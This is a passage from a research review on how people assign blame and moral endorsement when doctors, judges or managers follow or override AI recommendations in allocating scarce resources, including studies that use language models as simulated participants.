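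*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It reports three studies with 628 people, using vignettes about automated driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. The studies did not vary scarcity. People blamed an agent that had violated a norm more than one that had not, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, more blame for one agent meant less for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

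Both sets of results could be right, because participants had different information. In the vignettes by Meier and colleagues, they could see who had violated a norm. In the lending stories they had to guess, and they may have assumed that the human had more freedom to act differently. Also, the machines in the 2025 vignettes acted on their own, while the lending AI shared its work with an employee. The wording may have contributed too, since the lending experiments asked about responsibility, and an employee has duties that an AI does not.

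Carro and Lagnado (2026) test the machine's role more directly in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, again without scarcity. Participants read about an AI that made money for a user by hacking bank accounts, and rated the blame of the AI and the user on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
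| Human chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Human chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants shifted blame to the AI when it chose the harmful method, and letting it choose the goal too made almost no further difference. This fits the idea that people blame whoever was free to act otherwise. The two ratings add up to well over 100 in every row, so participants did not treat blame as a fixed quantity.

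Autonomy doesn't explain everything, however. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants judged the human more harshly than they had judged an AI for the same decision. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people hold humans and machines to the same standard. In another experiment, adding the AI's developer to the story reduced how far participants saw the user as a cause, but not how far they saw the AI as one. So the parties included in a story can affect judgements even when observers rate each one separately, though the lower rating then reflects a real change of opinion and not just arithmetic.

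A vignette about the ward should therefore state what the machine recommended, whether the recommendation contained an error, and whether the doctor could have noticed it. Otherwise observers will make their own assumptions, which may explain differences in blame between the doctor and the machine. Whether the doctor followed or rejected the recommendation also matters and needs its own comparison.

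### Paying to punish

Participants give up no money when they rate blame, so they may express more blame than they would act on. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) used real money instead. Decision-makers could keep 100 points for themselves, or keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice from a person or the AI model GPT-4 that urged them to be selfish or to share. The 100 points were a fixed sum, but the experiment did not involve scarcity because no one was competing for too few places.

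A separate group of 633 Americans then judged each combination of advice and choice. For each one, they had 70 points and could spend up to 20 to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. A hundred points were worth £4, and one in ten of these observers had one of their punishment decisions carried out.

Observers spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice. They spent 4.34 points if the advice had urged selfishness and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to share. It made no difference whether the advice came from a person or the AI. After selfish advice, for instance, the averages were 4.35 and 4.33.

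Observers assigned responsibility on a slider from 0 (all with the decision-maker) to 100 (all with the advisor). When someone followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human advisor and 35.7 for the AI. So observers held people a little more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human, but did not punish them more.

Leib and colleagues suggest several explanations for this gap, including that observers did not want to pay for more punishment. They also suggest that the difference in responsibility was too small to affect punishment, and a rough calculation supports this. Observers rated selfish people who had followed advice about 20 points less responsible than those who had ignored it, and punished them 1.8 points less. At that rate, a 2-point difference in responsibility would change punishment by less than 0.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for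 the difference in punishment between AI and human advice ran from −0.34 to 0.30, so punishment may have differed in line with responsibility, but by too little for the experiment to detect.

The formats also differed. The responsibility slider made observers compare the decision-maker with the advisor, but they could punish only the decision-maker. In a follow-up survey, 34% of the people who correctly predicted the punishment result said punishment should focus on the decision-maker and not the advisor. An observer who took that view had little reason to consider who wrote the advice.

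Paid punishment is also an imperfect measure of blame. Observers spent an average of 1.96 points punishing people who had shared with the charity, and 155 of the 633 observers never punished anyone. In other economic games that Malle reviews, people punished less when they could send a disapproving note, and many preferred compensating the victim to punishing the offender. When a study offers only punishment, people may therefore be using it to express disapproval.

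If researchers create a sense of scarcity by making observers poorer, as Liang and Li did, observers may punish less only because they have less to spend. The shortage should limit what the decision-maker can allocate, and observers should have the same budget in every condition.

### Feeling responsible with fewer options

Decision-makers can also rate their own responsibility, and these ratings depend on what they believe they could have done. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone, a task that didn't involve scarce resources. Participants watched ten videos in which the drone got into trouble, and had seven seconds each time to pick an action or reject them all. The screen always displayed six actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had blocked the unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one to choose from.

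Participants with a single available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. Reducing the number of actions from six to two made no significant difference. The single-action group also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about why it happened, as the theory of blame predicts. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ from those of the other groups. Ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed between the single-action and six-action groups, although the paper's abstract reports no change.

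In the study by Faas and colleagues, participants rated their responsibility after the tenth video, in which every action led to a crash. Those with several options felt more responsible than those with fewer, although neither group could have prevented the crash. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as people keep a meaningful choice. But it seems to have been the appearance of a choice that mattered, and they warn that designers might exploit this by offering options that make no difference.

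The groups' earlier experiences are another possible explanation. The single-action group had made better decisions in the first nine videos, because the AI never blocked the correct action. The other groups had caused more crashes by the time they answered the questions, and they may have felt more responsible partly because of those crashes. A researcher could check this by asking about responsibility after every decision.

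Scarcity and blocked options both restrict what a person can do, but on the ward they could have opposite effects. With twenty beds for twenty patients, the doctor's only sensible choice is to give everyone a bed. With four beds, she can choose among 4,845 groups of four patients. If people feel more responsible when they have a real choice, scarcity could make the doctor feel more responsible for who gets a bed, even while observers blame her less because she could not have saved everyone.

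## Comparing blame after a recommendation is followed or overridden

Suppose one intensive-care bed is left on the invented ward, and the machine recommends giving it to patient 4 instead of patient 9. One of them will die without the bed and the other would recover on an ordinary ward, but nobody yet knows which. The recommendation is correct if patient 4 is the one who needs the bed. The doctor can follow or override the recommendation, and it can be correct or incorrect, so there are four cases. The table gives an invented blame rating for the doctor in each case, from 0 to 100.

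| | Machine right (patient 4 needs the bed) | Machine wrong (patient 9 needs the bed) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows | Both live; blame 20 | Patient 9 dies; blame 55 |
| Doctor overrides | Patient 4 dies; blame 75 | Both live; blame 10 |

### Why a study needs all four cases

If the machine were right in every vignette, overriding it would appear to add 55 points of blame, but most of those points could be for the patient's death, which would happen only when the doctor overrode the machine. If the machine were always wrong, overriding would appear to reduce blame by 45 points, which could also be due to the death, since the patient would then die only when the doctor followed the machine.

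Comparing only the two cases in which somebody dies still doesn't isolate the effect of overriding, because the doctor who followed the machine had bad advice and the one who overrode it had correct advice. Overriding adds 20 points of blame in this comparison, but observers may be blaming the second doctor for rejecting correct advice rather than for overriding the machine.

With all four ratings, the researcher can separate these effects. Overriding adds 55 points to the doctor's blame when the machine is right and removes 45 when it is wrong, an average increase of 5. The same averaging shows that a death adds 50 points and that the doctor receives 15 points less blame when the machine is wrong. The 20-point difference in blame between the two deaths therefore consists of 5 points for overriding and 15 for the machine having been right.

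Four cases still don't show why overriding changes blame. Overriding adds 20 points of blame when a patient dies and removes 10 when both live. Observers may be comparing the doctor with the machine, blaming her more if she did worse and less if she did better. Or they may see an override as more fully her own act, which increases both blame and credit. With only two patients, both explanations fit the results. Adding a third patient can help separate them. If the machine recommends patient 4 and the doctor chooses patient 9, but patient 6 needed the bed and dies, the doctor has overridden a machine that was also wrong.

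Severe scarcity complicates the design further. If patients 4 and 9 would both die without the bed, a patient dies in all four cases, and the "right" choice is only the one with better odds. To test whether scarcity changes the blame for overriding, the researcher would also need the same four cases with a spare bed, making eight groups.

*When Humans Collaborate with AI* (Gill, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments on medical triage, tax filing and student grading, in which an AI system made a first assessment and a person then decided. People who overrode the AI received more blame for bad outcomes than people who followed it, and more credit for good ones. The invented ratings above have the same pattern. Only the triage setting suggests scarcity, but the scarcity would be imagined, and sorting patients by urgency need not mean that anyone goes without care. The experiments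 appeared as a conference abstract without ratings or sample sizes, so the abstract indicates the direction of the effects but not their size.

Gill and colleagues found no evidence that people shifted blame to the AI after a bad outcome, but after a good one people claimed more credit for themselves than they gave the AI. On these results, a decision-maker who overrides the AI risks more blame but can also earn more credit than one who follows it.

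### When the patient is always harmed

Studies of legal liability usually leave out good outcomes, because a malpractice case starts with an injury. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which Americans judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The scenario did not involve scarce resources. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher score means less liability.

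*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants in 2023 and added members of the German public and German physicians. German courts appoint their own medical experts and rely heavily on them, so physicians' opinions matter more there than a lay jury's.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
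|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a 7-point scale.)

Rejecting advice to give the standard dose lowered the doctor's rating in every group. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it and giving standard care improved the doctor's rating little or not at all. These ratings give little support to legal scholars' worry that malpractice law would push doctors away from unusual AI advice.

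Tacconelli and colleagues describe the American results as a replication. The pattern is the same, but the effect is much smaller. Averaged over both kinds of advice, accepting it improved ratings by 1.22 points in 2020 and only 0.42 in 2023. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI, but the later survey also worded the question differently, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

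None of these ratings can show that people object to overriding itself rather than to rejecting correct advice. The patient always came to harm, so the advice the doctor accepted was always wrong, and the advice she rejected was, by implication, right. Tobia and colleagues point this out. The distinction hardly matters to a doctor worried about being sued, since she will be in court only if something has gone wrong, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know what observers are blaming her for.

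### What the machine's success tells a jury

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a radiology experiment that included a group with no AI for comparison. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the study in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality, though the cases did not involve scarce resources. In one case, a stroke patient had bleeding in the brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

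The radiologist fared about 6 points better when the AI made the same mistake, and about 19 points worse when the radiologist contradicted a correct AI. The radiologist made the same error each time, but it looked more avoidable when the AI had found the bleed. The theory of blame described earlier predicts harsher judgements in that case. Jurors may therefore have been reacting to evidence that the scan was readable, and might have reacted in the same way if a colleague had spotted the bleed.

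When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share of verdicts for the patient from a half to a third. A vignette about the ward should therefore either give every participant the machine's error rate or vary it deliberately.

In a follow-up study, *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), Bernstein, Penn State radiologist Michael Bruno and colleagues gave mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case, again one that did not involve scarce resources. They varied how the radiologist worked with the AI. Jurors were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable if the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once.

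Jurors probably took the second reading as a sign of care. If so, the blame for an override depends partly on how the person reached the decision, which observers have to guess when a vignette includes only that "the doctor disagreed." AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect the radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

People may also blame the hospital that bought the machine. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, which covers harm to patients rather than scarcity. In its summary of the work, the University of Cambridge cautions hospitals against relying on AI alone, but that is different from having a doctor who follows the AI's advice. A four-case study should measure blame for both the doctor and the hospital, because a hospital that requires its doctors to follow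 the machine could reduce the blame they receive and increase its own.

### Judges who follow or reject an algorithm

Experiments about blame for public officials have not found the penalty for overriding that appears in the medical studies. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) described a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. The case did not involve scarce resources. Depending on the version, the judge decided alone, followed an algorithm that recommended probation, or overrode one that recommended prison.

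In the first study, which used two American samples from 2021 with 2,765 people, participants blamed the judge slightly more than when the judge had decided alone, by 9% of the length of the scale if the judge had agreed with the algorithm and 6% if the judge had disagreed. The second study, with 1,423 people in March 2022, found no significant differences. Following the algorithm did not reduce blame for the judge in either study. Participants rated each party separately, and they also blamed the algorithm for recommending probation. Advice from an experienced probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm.

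These experiments also cover only two of the four cases, because the outcome was always a death. The similar ratings might mean that people don't care whether a judge follows an algorithm. Two opposite reactions might also have offset each other, if participants respected the dissenting judge more for being independent but less for ignoring a correct warning. There is some evidence of the first reaction, since participants who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement placed more blame on a judge who had agreed with the algorithm. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this opinion explains about 66% of the extra blame for agreeing. But the extra blame was small and statistically insignificant, and participants gave their opinions after learning about the death.

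The missing cases would have been hard to write. If a judge sends someone to prison, nobody learns whether that person would have driven drunk again. Similarly, nobody knows whether a patient who died without a bed on the ward would have survived with one. A vignette can state the answer, but observers then know something that no real family, hospital or court could know.

The averages don't show that blame varied with participants' trust in experts. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, those who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. When the judge accepted it, they assigned about 17% less, although the evidence for this second difference is weak. The paper's abstract describes this as trust in elites, but the questions covered seven kinds of experts. The vignette's wording may have contributed, because Ozer and colleagues told participants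 that "computer scientists and criminal justice experts" had designed the algorithm, which encouraged them to treat its advice as expert advice. Overriding the algorithm could therefore draw more blame from a sample that trusts experts than from one that doesn't, even if both read the same story.

It isn't clear why the judges escaped the penalty that doctors received. One possibility is that people expect a judge to weigh a case personally, whereas a scan either shows a bleed or doesn't. Participants also judged different things, reasonableness or liability in the medical studies and blame in the study by Ozer and colleagues. The doctor on the ward resembles both the judges and the doctors in these studies. Predicting who will survive is a technical task, but deciding who should get the last bed also involves a moral judgement, which observers may want her to make herself.

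### Following advice for protection

If overriding advice attracts more blame than following it, a decision-maker may follow advice she thinks is wrong. Because of this defensive motive, a low override rate can reflect fear of blame rather than agreement.

The effect of a blame gap on a doctor's decision depends on its size and on how likely she thinks the machine is to be wrong. Suppose she expects blame only if a patient dies, with the ratings from the invented table of 55 if she followed the machine and 75 if she overrode it. If she thinks the machine has a 50% chance of being wrong, her expected blame is 27.5 for following it and 37.5 for overriding it. To minimise blame, she should override only if she is at least 58% sure that the machine is wrong. Between 50% and 58%, following the machine minimises her expected blame, but overriding it gives the patient a better chance. Because this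 range is narrow, a blame gap of this size would prevent overrides only in close cases. If the ratings were 30 and 90, the threshold would rise to 75%, and the gap would prevent many more overrides.

Bail decisions offer real-world evidence, though none of it concerns scarcity. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a June 2011 change in Kentucky, where judges already had access to predictions of whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. The state began recommending that judges not require money for the release of defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. The predictions stayed the same, so judges who had been using them learned nothing new about defendants. Even so, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the predictions, Albright estimates that the recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near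 the cut-off.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. The results fit this explanation, but judges may instead have treated the recommendation as official policy or found it easier to accept. Ozer and colleagues also found no such protection when they asked the public, which seems to conflict with Albright's explanation. Both could be right if judges overestimate the protection, or if they worry more about colleagues and newspapers than about ordinary voters. Because the defensive motive depends on the blame decision-makers expect, researchers should ask them about it directly instead of inferring it from observers' ratings.

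Elections provide another test because they increase public scrutiny without improving the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. This looks like self-protection, but the judges may have been relying on severity, rather than the algorithm, to avoid voters' blame. Detaining a dangerous-looking defendant is the safe choice before an election whether or not a machine recommends it. If judges also followed lenient recommendations more often before elections, that would be better evidence that they were using the algorithm to avoid blame.

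The 2023 paper *Managerial advice-taking*, by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, tested the motive by varying whether managers could blame their adviser. The 143 managers, from German-speaking countries, forecast sales of walking aids, a task that didn't involve allocating scarce resources. The researchers assigned each manager either a human marketing expert or an AI system as an adviser, and both gave the same deliberately poor forecast. Managers whose forecasts missed by more than 10% had to write a justification of at least 200 characters, but those in the "blamable" condition were exempt if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

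| Adviser | Average adjustment, not blamable | Average adjustment, blamable |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI system | 5.18% | 5.99% |

As the defensive motive predicts, managers with a human adviser changed the poor forecast less when they could blame the expert for it, and their average error rose from 16.98% to 18.40%. Managers with an AI adviser did not change the forecast less when they could blame the AI, and their average error stayed at about 17%. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers doubted whether their superiors would accept a machine as a scapegoat. However, managers who felt more at ease interacting with the AI did adjust its blamable forecasts less, by 4.48% compared with 6.85%.

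This is only weak evidence that people don't use machines defensively. Only 23 managers had a blamable human adviser and 33 a blamable AI, and the difference between the two kinds of adviser was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The threat was also mild, since writing 200 characters is tedious but not shameful. Managers could avoid it only by leaving the forecast unchanged, so the share who did so would be a more direct measure than the average adjustment, which also depends on how much the others changed the forecast.

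The managers felt less responsible when they could blame the adviser than when they couldn't, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. With the AI, however, being able to blame it did not lead them to adjust the forecast any less. A study that inferred felt responsibility from the size of the adjustment would therefore have missed the drop in the AI group.

To test whether doctors follow the machine out of fear or agreement, a researcher could ask each doctor to choose a patient before she sees the recommendation, then randomly vary whether a committee will review only overrides or all decisions equally. A doctor who first chose patient 9 but gives the bed to patient 4 may have come to agree with the machine, so the researcher should also ask her privately afterward which patient she now thinks should have had the bed. If doctors give up their first choice more often when the committee reviews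 only overrides, and still privately prefer it, they are probably following the machine to protect themselves.

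## Asking whether an allocation is morally acceptable

Judging an allocation wrong differs from blaming the doctor who made it, so researchers need to ask about moral endorsement separately. On the invented ward, observers could endorse or reject the procedure for choosing patients, the list of patients who got beds, or the doctor's decision to rely on a machine.

### Procedure, result and reliance

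| What the observer judges | Sample question | One observer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Is it morally acceptable to give the beds to the patients with the best chance of surviving? | Yes, because it saves the most lives |
| Result | Is it morally acceptable that patient 4 got a bed and patient 9 did not? | No, because patient 9 has three young children |
| Reliance on the machine | Was it morally acceptable for the doctor to use the machine's list? | Yes, because she checked it against the charts |

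These answers are compatible, but if the only question is "Was the allocation morally acceptable?", the observer has to choose one, and the researcher can't tell which. This matters most when a study varies scarcity. With twenty beds for twenty patients, everyone gets one, so there is little to object to in the result. Endorsement could therefore fall when beds are scarce, even if nobody's opinion of the machine has changed.

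Psychologists distinguish procedural fairness, the fairness of how a decision is made, from distributive fairness, the fairness of its result. *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) examines what each contributes when AI allocates resources. People can rate the same decision-maker differently on the two. In an experiment covered in Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, 64% of participants chose an algorithm over a person to redistribute earnings between two players, yet participants were happier with the decisions that people made. The money was real but not scarce in the sense used here, because both players could get a share.

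"Procedure" can mean the rule or whoever applies it. Either a doctor or a machine can rank patients by their chance of survival or run a lottery. If a questionnaire offers "an algorithm" and "a lottery" as alternatives, someone who chooses the algorithm may only be saying that beds should go to the patients who would benefit most.

### Opposite verdicts on algorithms

In *Resource allocation by algorithms: people prefer almost any alternative*, a study in *AI & Society*, more than 1,400 participants judged five procedures, including an algorithm, for allocating five kinds of goods in imagined conditions of scarcity. They rated the algorithm poorly, which was linked to how opaque they thought it was. Its disadvantage was smaller for goods that save lives.

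That smaller penalty could mean that people like the alternatives less when lives are at stake, not that they are more comfortable with algorithms. The penalty is the gap between the algorithm's rating and the ratings of the alternatives. If people rate an algorithm 3 and a lottery 5 for handing out concert tickets, but 3 and 4 for handing out ventilators, the penalty halves although the algorithm's rating stays the same. Lotteries do seem unpopular when lives depend on them. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (2025), people rated the fairness of procedures for allocating ventilators in an imagined shortage. Choosing at random got the lowest average, 2.4, while first come, first served got 3.3 and giving priority to patients with the best chance of survival got the highest, 5.0.

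*Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) reports the opposite view of algorithms in schools. The study surveyed a nationally representative sample of American parents about how a school should allocate tutoring in an imagined shortage. Parents considered a predictive algorithm fairer than the traditional alternatives of administrative rules, a lottery, petitions from families and professional judgement. The algorithm's advantage was greatest over the lottery.

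The nature of the task is a more likely reason for the two studies' disagreement than the stakes. Tutoring doesn't save lives, so based on the AI & Society results, the algorithm should have faced a large penalty in schools. But a school that wants to help students before they fail has to predict who will struggle, which is an obvious job for an algorithm, and parents who can see what an algorithm is for may find it less opaque. The lottery was also a weak alternative because it ignores need. That can't be the whole explanation, because parents on average also rated the algorithm as fairer than a school counsellor, who can take need into account.

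That average combines groups with different preferences. Parents with lower socioeconomic status and conservative parents favoured the personal knowledge of counsellors and parents, while those with higher status and liberal parents preferred the algorithm's impersonal approach. After parents read about algorithmic bias, opposition was strongest among those the bias would most directly disadvantage. A sample with few such parents would make the algorithm look more acceptable than it is to them.

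### When the machine is better, or only as good

People's views of a machine also depend on how well they think it performs. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, ran a series of studies on ranking patients by urgency (imagined scarcity). They first asked 50 British residents what computer programs and human staff would each do well, then used the answers to build a questionnaire for 800 people. Participants saw human staff as better at thinking for themselves and at feeling emotion, and programs as better at avoiding bias and error.

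In three further studies of 930 people, Rolison and colleagues varied how well the program or the staff did on these qualities. When the program did better, especially at avoiding bias and error, preferences switched from the staff to the program. Earlier research had found that people wanted a physician's assessment even when a program was as good or better. Rolison and colleagues point out that those studies described only overall performance, whereas theirs described performance on each quality. Participants who read that a program makes fewer biased decisions have a specific reason to prefer it, which an overall accuracy score doesn't give them.

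Rolison and colleagues submitted their paper in January 2023, so their participants had little experience with present-day chatbots. More recent evidence also suggests that matching human performance isn't enough for people to accept AI. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) studied AI in decisions about welfare benefits. These benefits weren't a scarce resource, because one person's benefit doesn't come out of another's. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, many British participants preferred human case workers even if AI would be equally fast and accurate, and mentioning a right of appeal made little difference. Claimants and non-claimants had different preferences, and the researchers warn against designing such systems around the majority's wishes.

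Researchers in Ireland, Canada and New Zealand studied bias more closely in three experiments in 2022. In the first, 119 people imagined applying for a job. They thought an AI system would be more impartial than a human resources manager, but 76.7% still wanted the manager to decide. They also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One participant explained that a machine would not take their charm into account.

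In the second experiment, 369 people chose between a biased person and an AI system that ignored traits such as age and gender. The decisions concerned hiring, layoffs, university places and loans. When the person's bias favoured participants, 63% chose the person, but only 19% did when the bias was against them. When participants didn't know which way the bias would go, 63% chose the AI.

These figures measure self-interest more than moral judgement, because participants were asked which procedure they would prefer if they wanted the job or the loan. The version in which they didn't know the direction of the bias comes closest to measuring moral judgement. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's test of fairness, in which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society. For the ward, a researcher should ask participants to judge as an outsider, as a patient, or as someone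 who might be any of the twenty patients, and compare the answers.

### Handing over one's own decision

Most of these participants judged or chose a procedure without allocating anything themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) put 5,639 people in the decision-maker's position. Each could choose between a $5 donation to a charity that would provide one child with a mosquito net and a $7 donation to another charity that would provide seven children with vitamin A supplements. The smaller donation was the default. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision to an AI system or to another participant, depending on their group. When the donations were real, participants faced real scarcity because only one of the two charities could receive the money, although the researchers paid out for only one participant in ten.

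People delegated more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was a person, but most of those who could use the AI still decided for themselves. In the first study, mostly of students in Karlsruhe, the rates were 17% for the AI and 6.75% for the person. In the second, with broader German and American samples, they were 27.8% and 18.32%.

Someone may delegate a painful choice only to be rid of it, so delegating does not necessarily mean endorsing the delegate. In the second study, 41.0% of people who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to a person said they wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 19% of those who delegated to the AI. A more common reason for choosing the AI, given by 44%, was that it would make a better decision.

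Hüholt and Szech suspect that this second explanation is partly an excuse. In the second study, some participants faced a real donation and others a hypothetical one, and all rated how capable AI was of making such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. People may therefore have rated AI more highly because they had a use for it. The difference was small, though, and every average was below the middle of the scale, so even the group that delegated most did not, on average, endorse AI as a judge of such decisions.

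Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% and lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. Delegation to the AI was therefore about 13% lower when the decision was hypothetical. The paper describes it as 40% less likely, which overstates the difference because the 40% comes from an odds ratio that compares the change for AI with the opposite change for human delegates.

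The real and hypothetical versions also differed in effort, because people who kept the decision had to choose a charity only when the donation was real. A wish to avoid that work could explain why delegation to the AI rose, but not why delegation to a person fell.

### Why the answers differ

| Study | What participants did | Alternative to the machine | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Resource allocation by algorithms* | Judged procedures | Various other procedures | Almost any alternative |
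| Johnson and Zhang | Judged the fairness of procedures | Rules, lottery, petitions, professional judgement | Algorithm |
| Rolison and colleagues | Judged who should rank patients | Healthcare staff | Staff, unless the program performed better |
| Impartiality experiments, 2022 | Chose who would decide about them | Manager or official | Depended on the person's bias |
| Hüholt and Szech | Kept or delegated their own decision | Another participant | AI |

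Part of the disagreement comes from the questions asked. A doctor may think that machines shouldn't choose who gets a bed and still be relieved to let one choose at three in the morning. Her survey answer would then conflict with her behaviour on the ward, though neither would be a mistake.

The alternatives to the machine differed just as much. Hüholt and Szech's human delegate was a stranger with no special knowledge, whereas Rolison's participants compared the program with healthcare staff. People may prefer a machine to a stranger but an experienced doctor to a machine. For the ward, the fairest comparison would keep the rule constant, so that a doctor, a committee and a machine all rank patients by their chance of survival. Any remaining difference in endorsement would then reflect who applies the rule. A study could add a lottery, run by either a doctor or a machine, as a separate condition.

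The effect of the stakes is harder to judge because the studies with the highest stakes were all hypothetical. Strand and colleagues' crisis scenario hardly changed which principles people supported, so describing dying patients may not change people's views of machines much either. Real donations did change behaviour in Hüholt and Szech's experiment, but only by about four or five percentage points, which is less than the gap between the two delegates. A researcher could combine the approaches by giving participants a few real vouchers to allocate, letting some of them delegate to a machine, and asking all of them whether delegating is morally acceptable. If those who can delegate find it more acceptable than those who can't, that would support the idea that people who can delegate are justifying themselves.

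### Language models in place of participants

Studies of this kind need many participants, and some researchers now simulate them with language models, the technology behind chatbots. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested how well this works for scarce kidneys by comparing 12 models, some in two modes, with human answers that Chan and colleagues had published in 2024. In the imagined scenario, two patients needed the same kidney. Patient B had a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking or smoking, and patient A did not. Responsibility here means the patient's responsibility for the illness, not the decision-maker's for the allocation.

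The models and the people both rated patient B as responsible for the habit, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5, but they allocated the kidney differently. Of the human participants, 67.6% gave it to patient A, 3.2% gave it to patient B, and the rest left it to chance. Most of the models left it to chance nearly every time. Models that reason step by step before answering chose patient A 9.4% of the time, and the other models chose patient A 24.7% of the time.

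People's and models' judgments of responsibility agree less than their matching averages suggest. Both averages were close to the top of the scale because hardly anyone would deny that a heavy drinker has some responsibility for drinking. Models without step-by-step reasoning gave lower ratings than people did when asked whether patient B was responsible for the disease or for being refused the kidney. Models with and without such reasoning also gave lower ratings than people did when asked whether it was the patient's own fault.

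People's answers again show the difference between a procedure and its result. Two-thirds of them gave the kidney to patient A, but their average agreement that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of patient B's behaviour was 3.9 out of 7, near the middle of the scale. Some may have chosen patient A despite doubts about the rule. The average could also combine two groups, one that approved of the rule and one that didn't. A researcher could check this by comparing the ratings of people who chose patient A with those of everyone else. The models' average was 5.6, so they rated the rule as clearly unfair.

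"Leave it to chance" may also mean different things for models and people. In the models' written reasoning, the patient's responsibility was usually acknowledged and then set aside for the sake of fairness. In ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026), Hosseini suggests that people often express indecision because they don't want to be the one who chooses. Researchers who offer a random option should therefore ask participants why they took it.

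*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found almost the opposite behaviour. In a scenario of imagined scarcity, it gave models pairs of patients who differed in traits such as age, drinking and number of dependents. The models, which included GPT-4o from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, rarely flipped a coin even when they had the option. In the later study, Hosseini and colleagues tried several wordings of the random option and concluded that wording didn't explain the contrast. Their patients were identical except for the harmful habit, so a model that disregarded the habit had no other basis for choosing between them. The models they tested were also newer, which may have contributed to the contrast.

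In both studies, the models' answers varied too little. Across 14 of the earlier study's scenarios, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. Each model answered the scenarios 60 times, but treating each run as a separate participant makes the results look far more precise than they are.

When researchers compare two conditions, a model's errors cancel out if it rates everything one point too high, but not if the errors differ between conditions, as they did in Hosseini and colleagues' study. In some versions of their story, patient B knew the habit could damage the kidneys. In others, patient B neither knew nor had easy access to the information. This hardly affected people's answers, but the models assigned much less responsibility when the patient couldn't have known. Models without step-by-step reasoning chose patient A 37.4%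 of the time when patient B knew and 12.6% when patient B didn't. A researcher who used only models would have reported a large effect of knowledge that barely exists in the human data.

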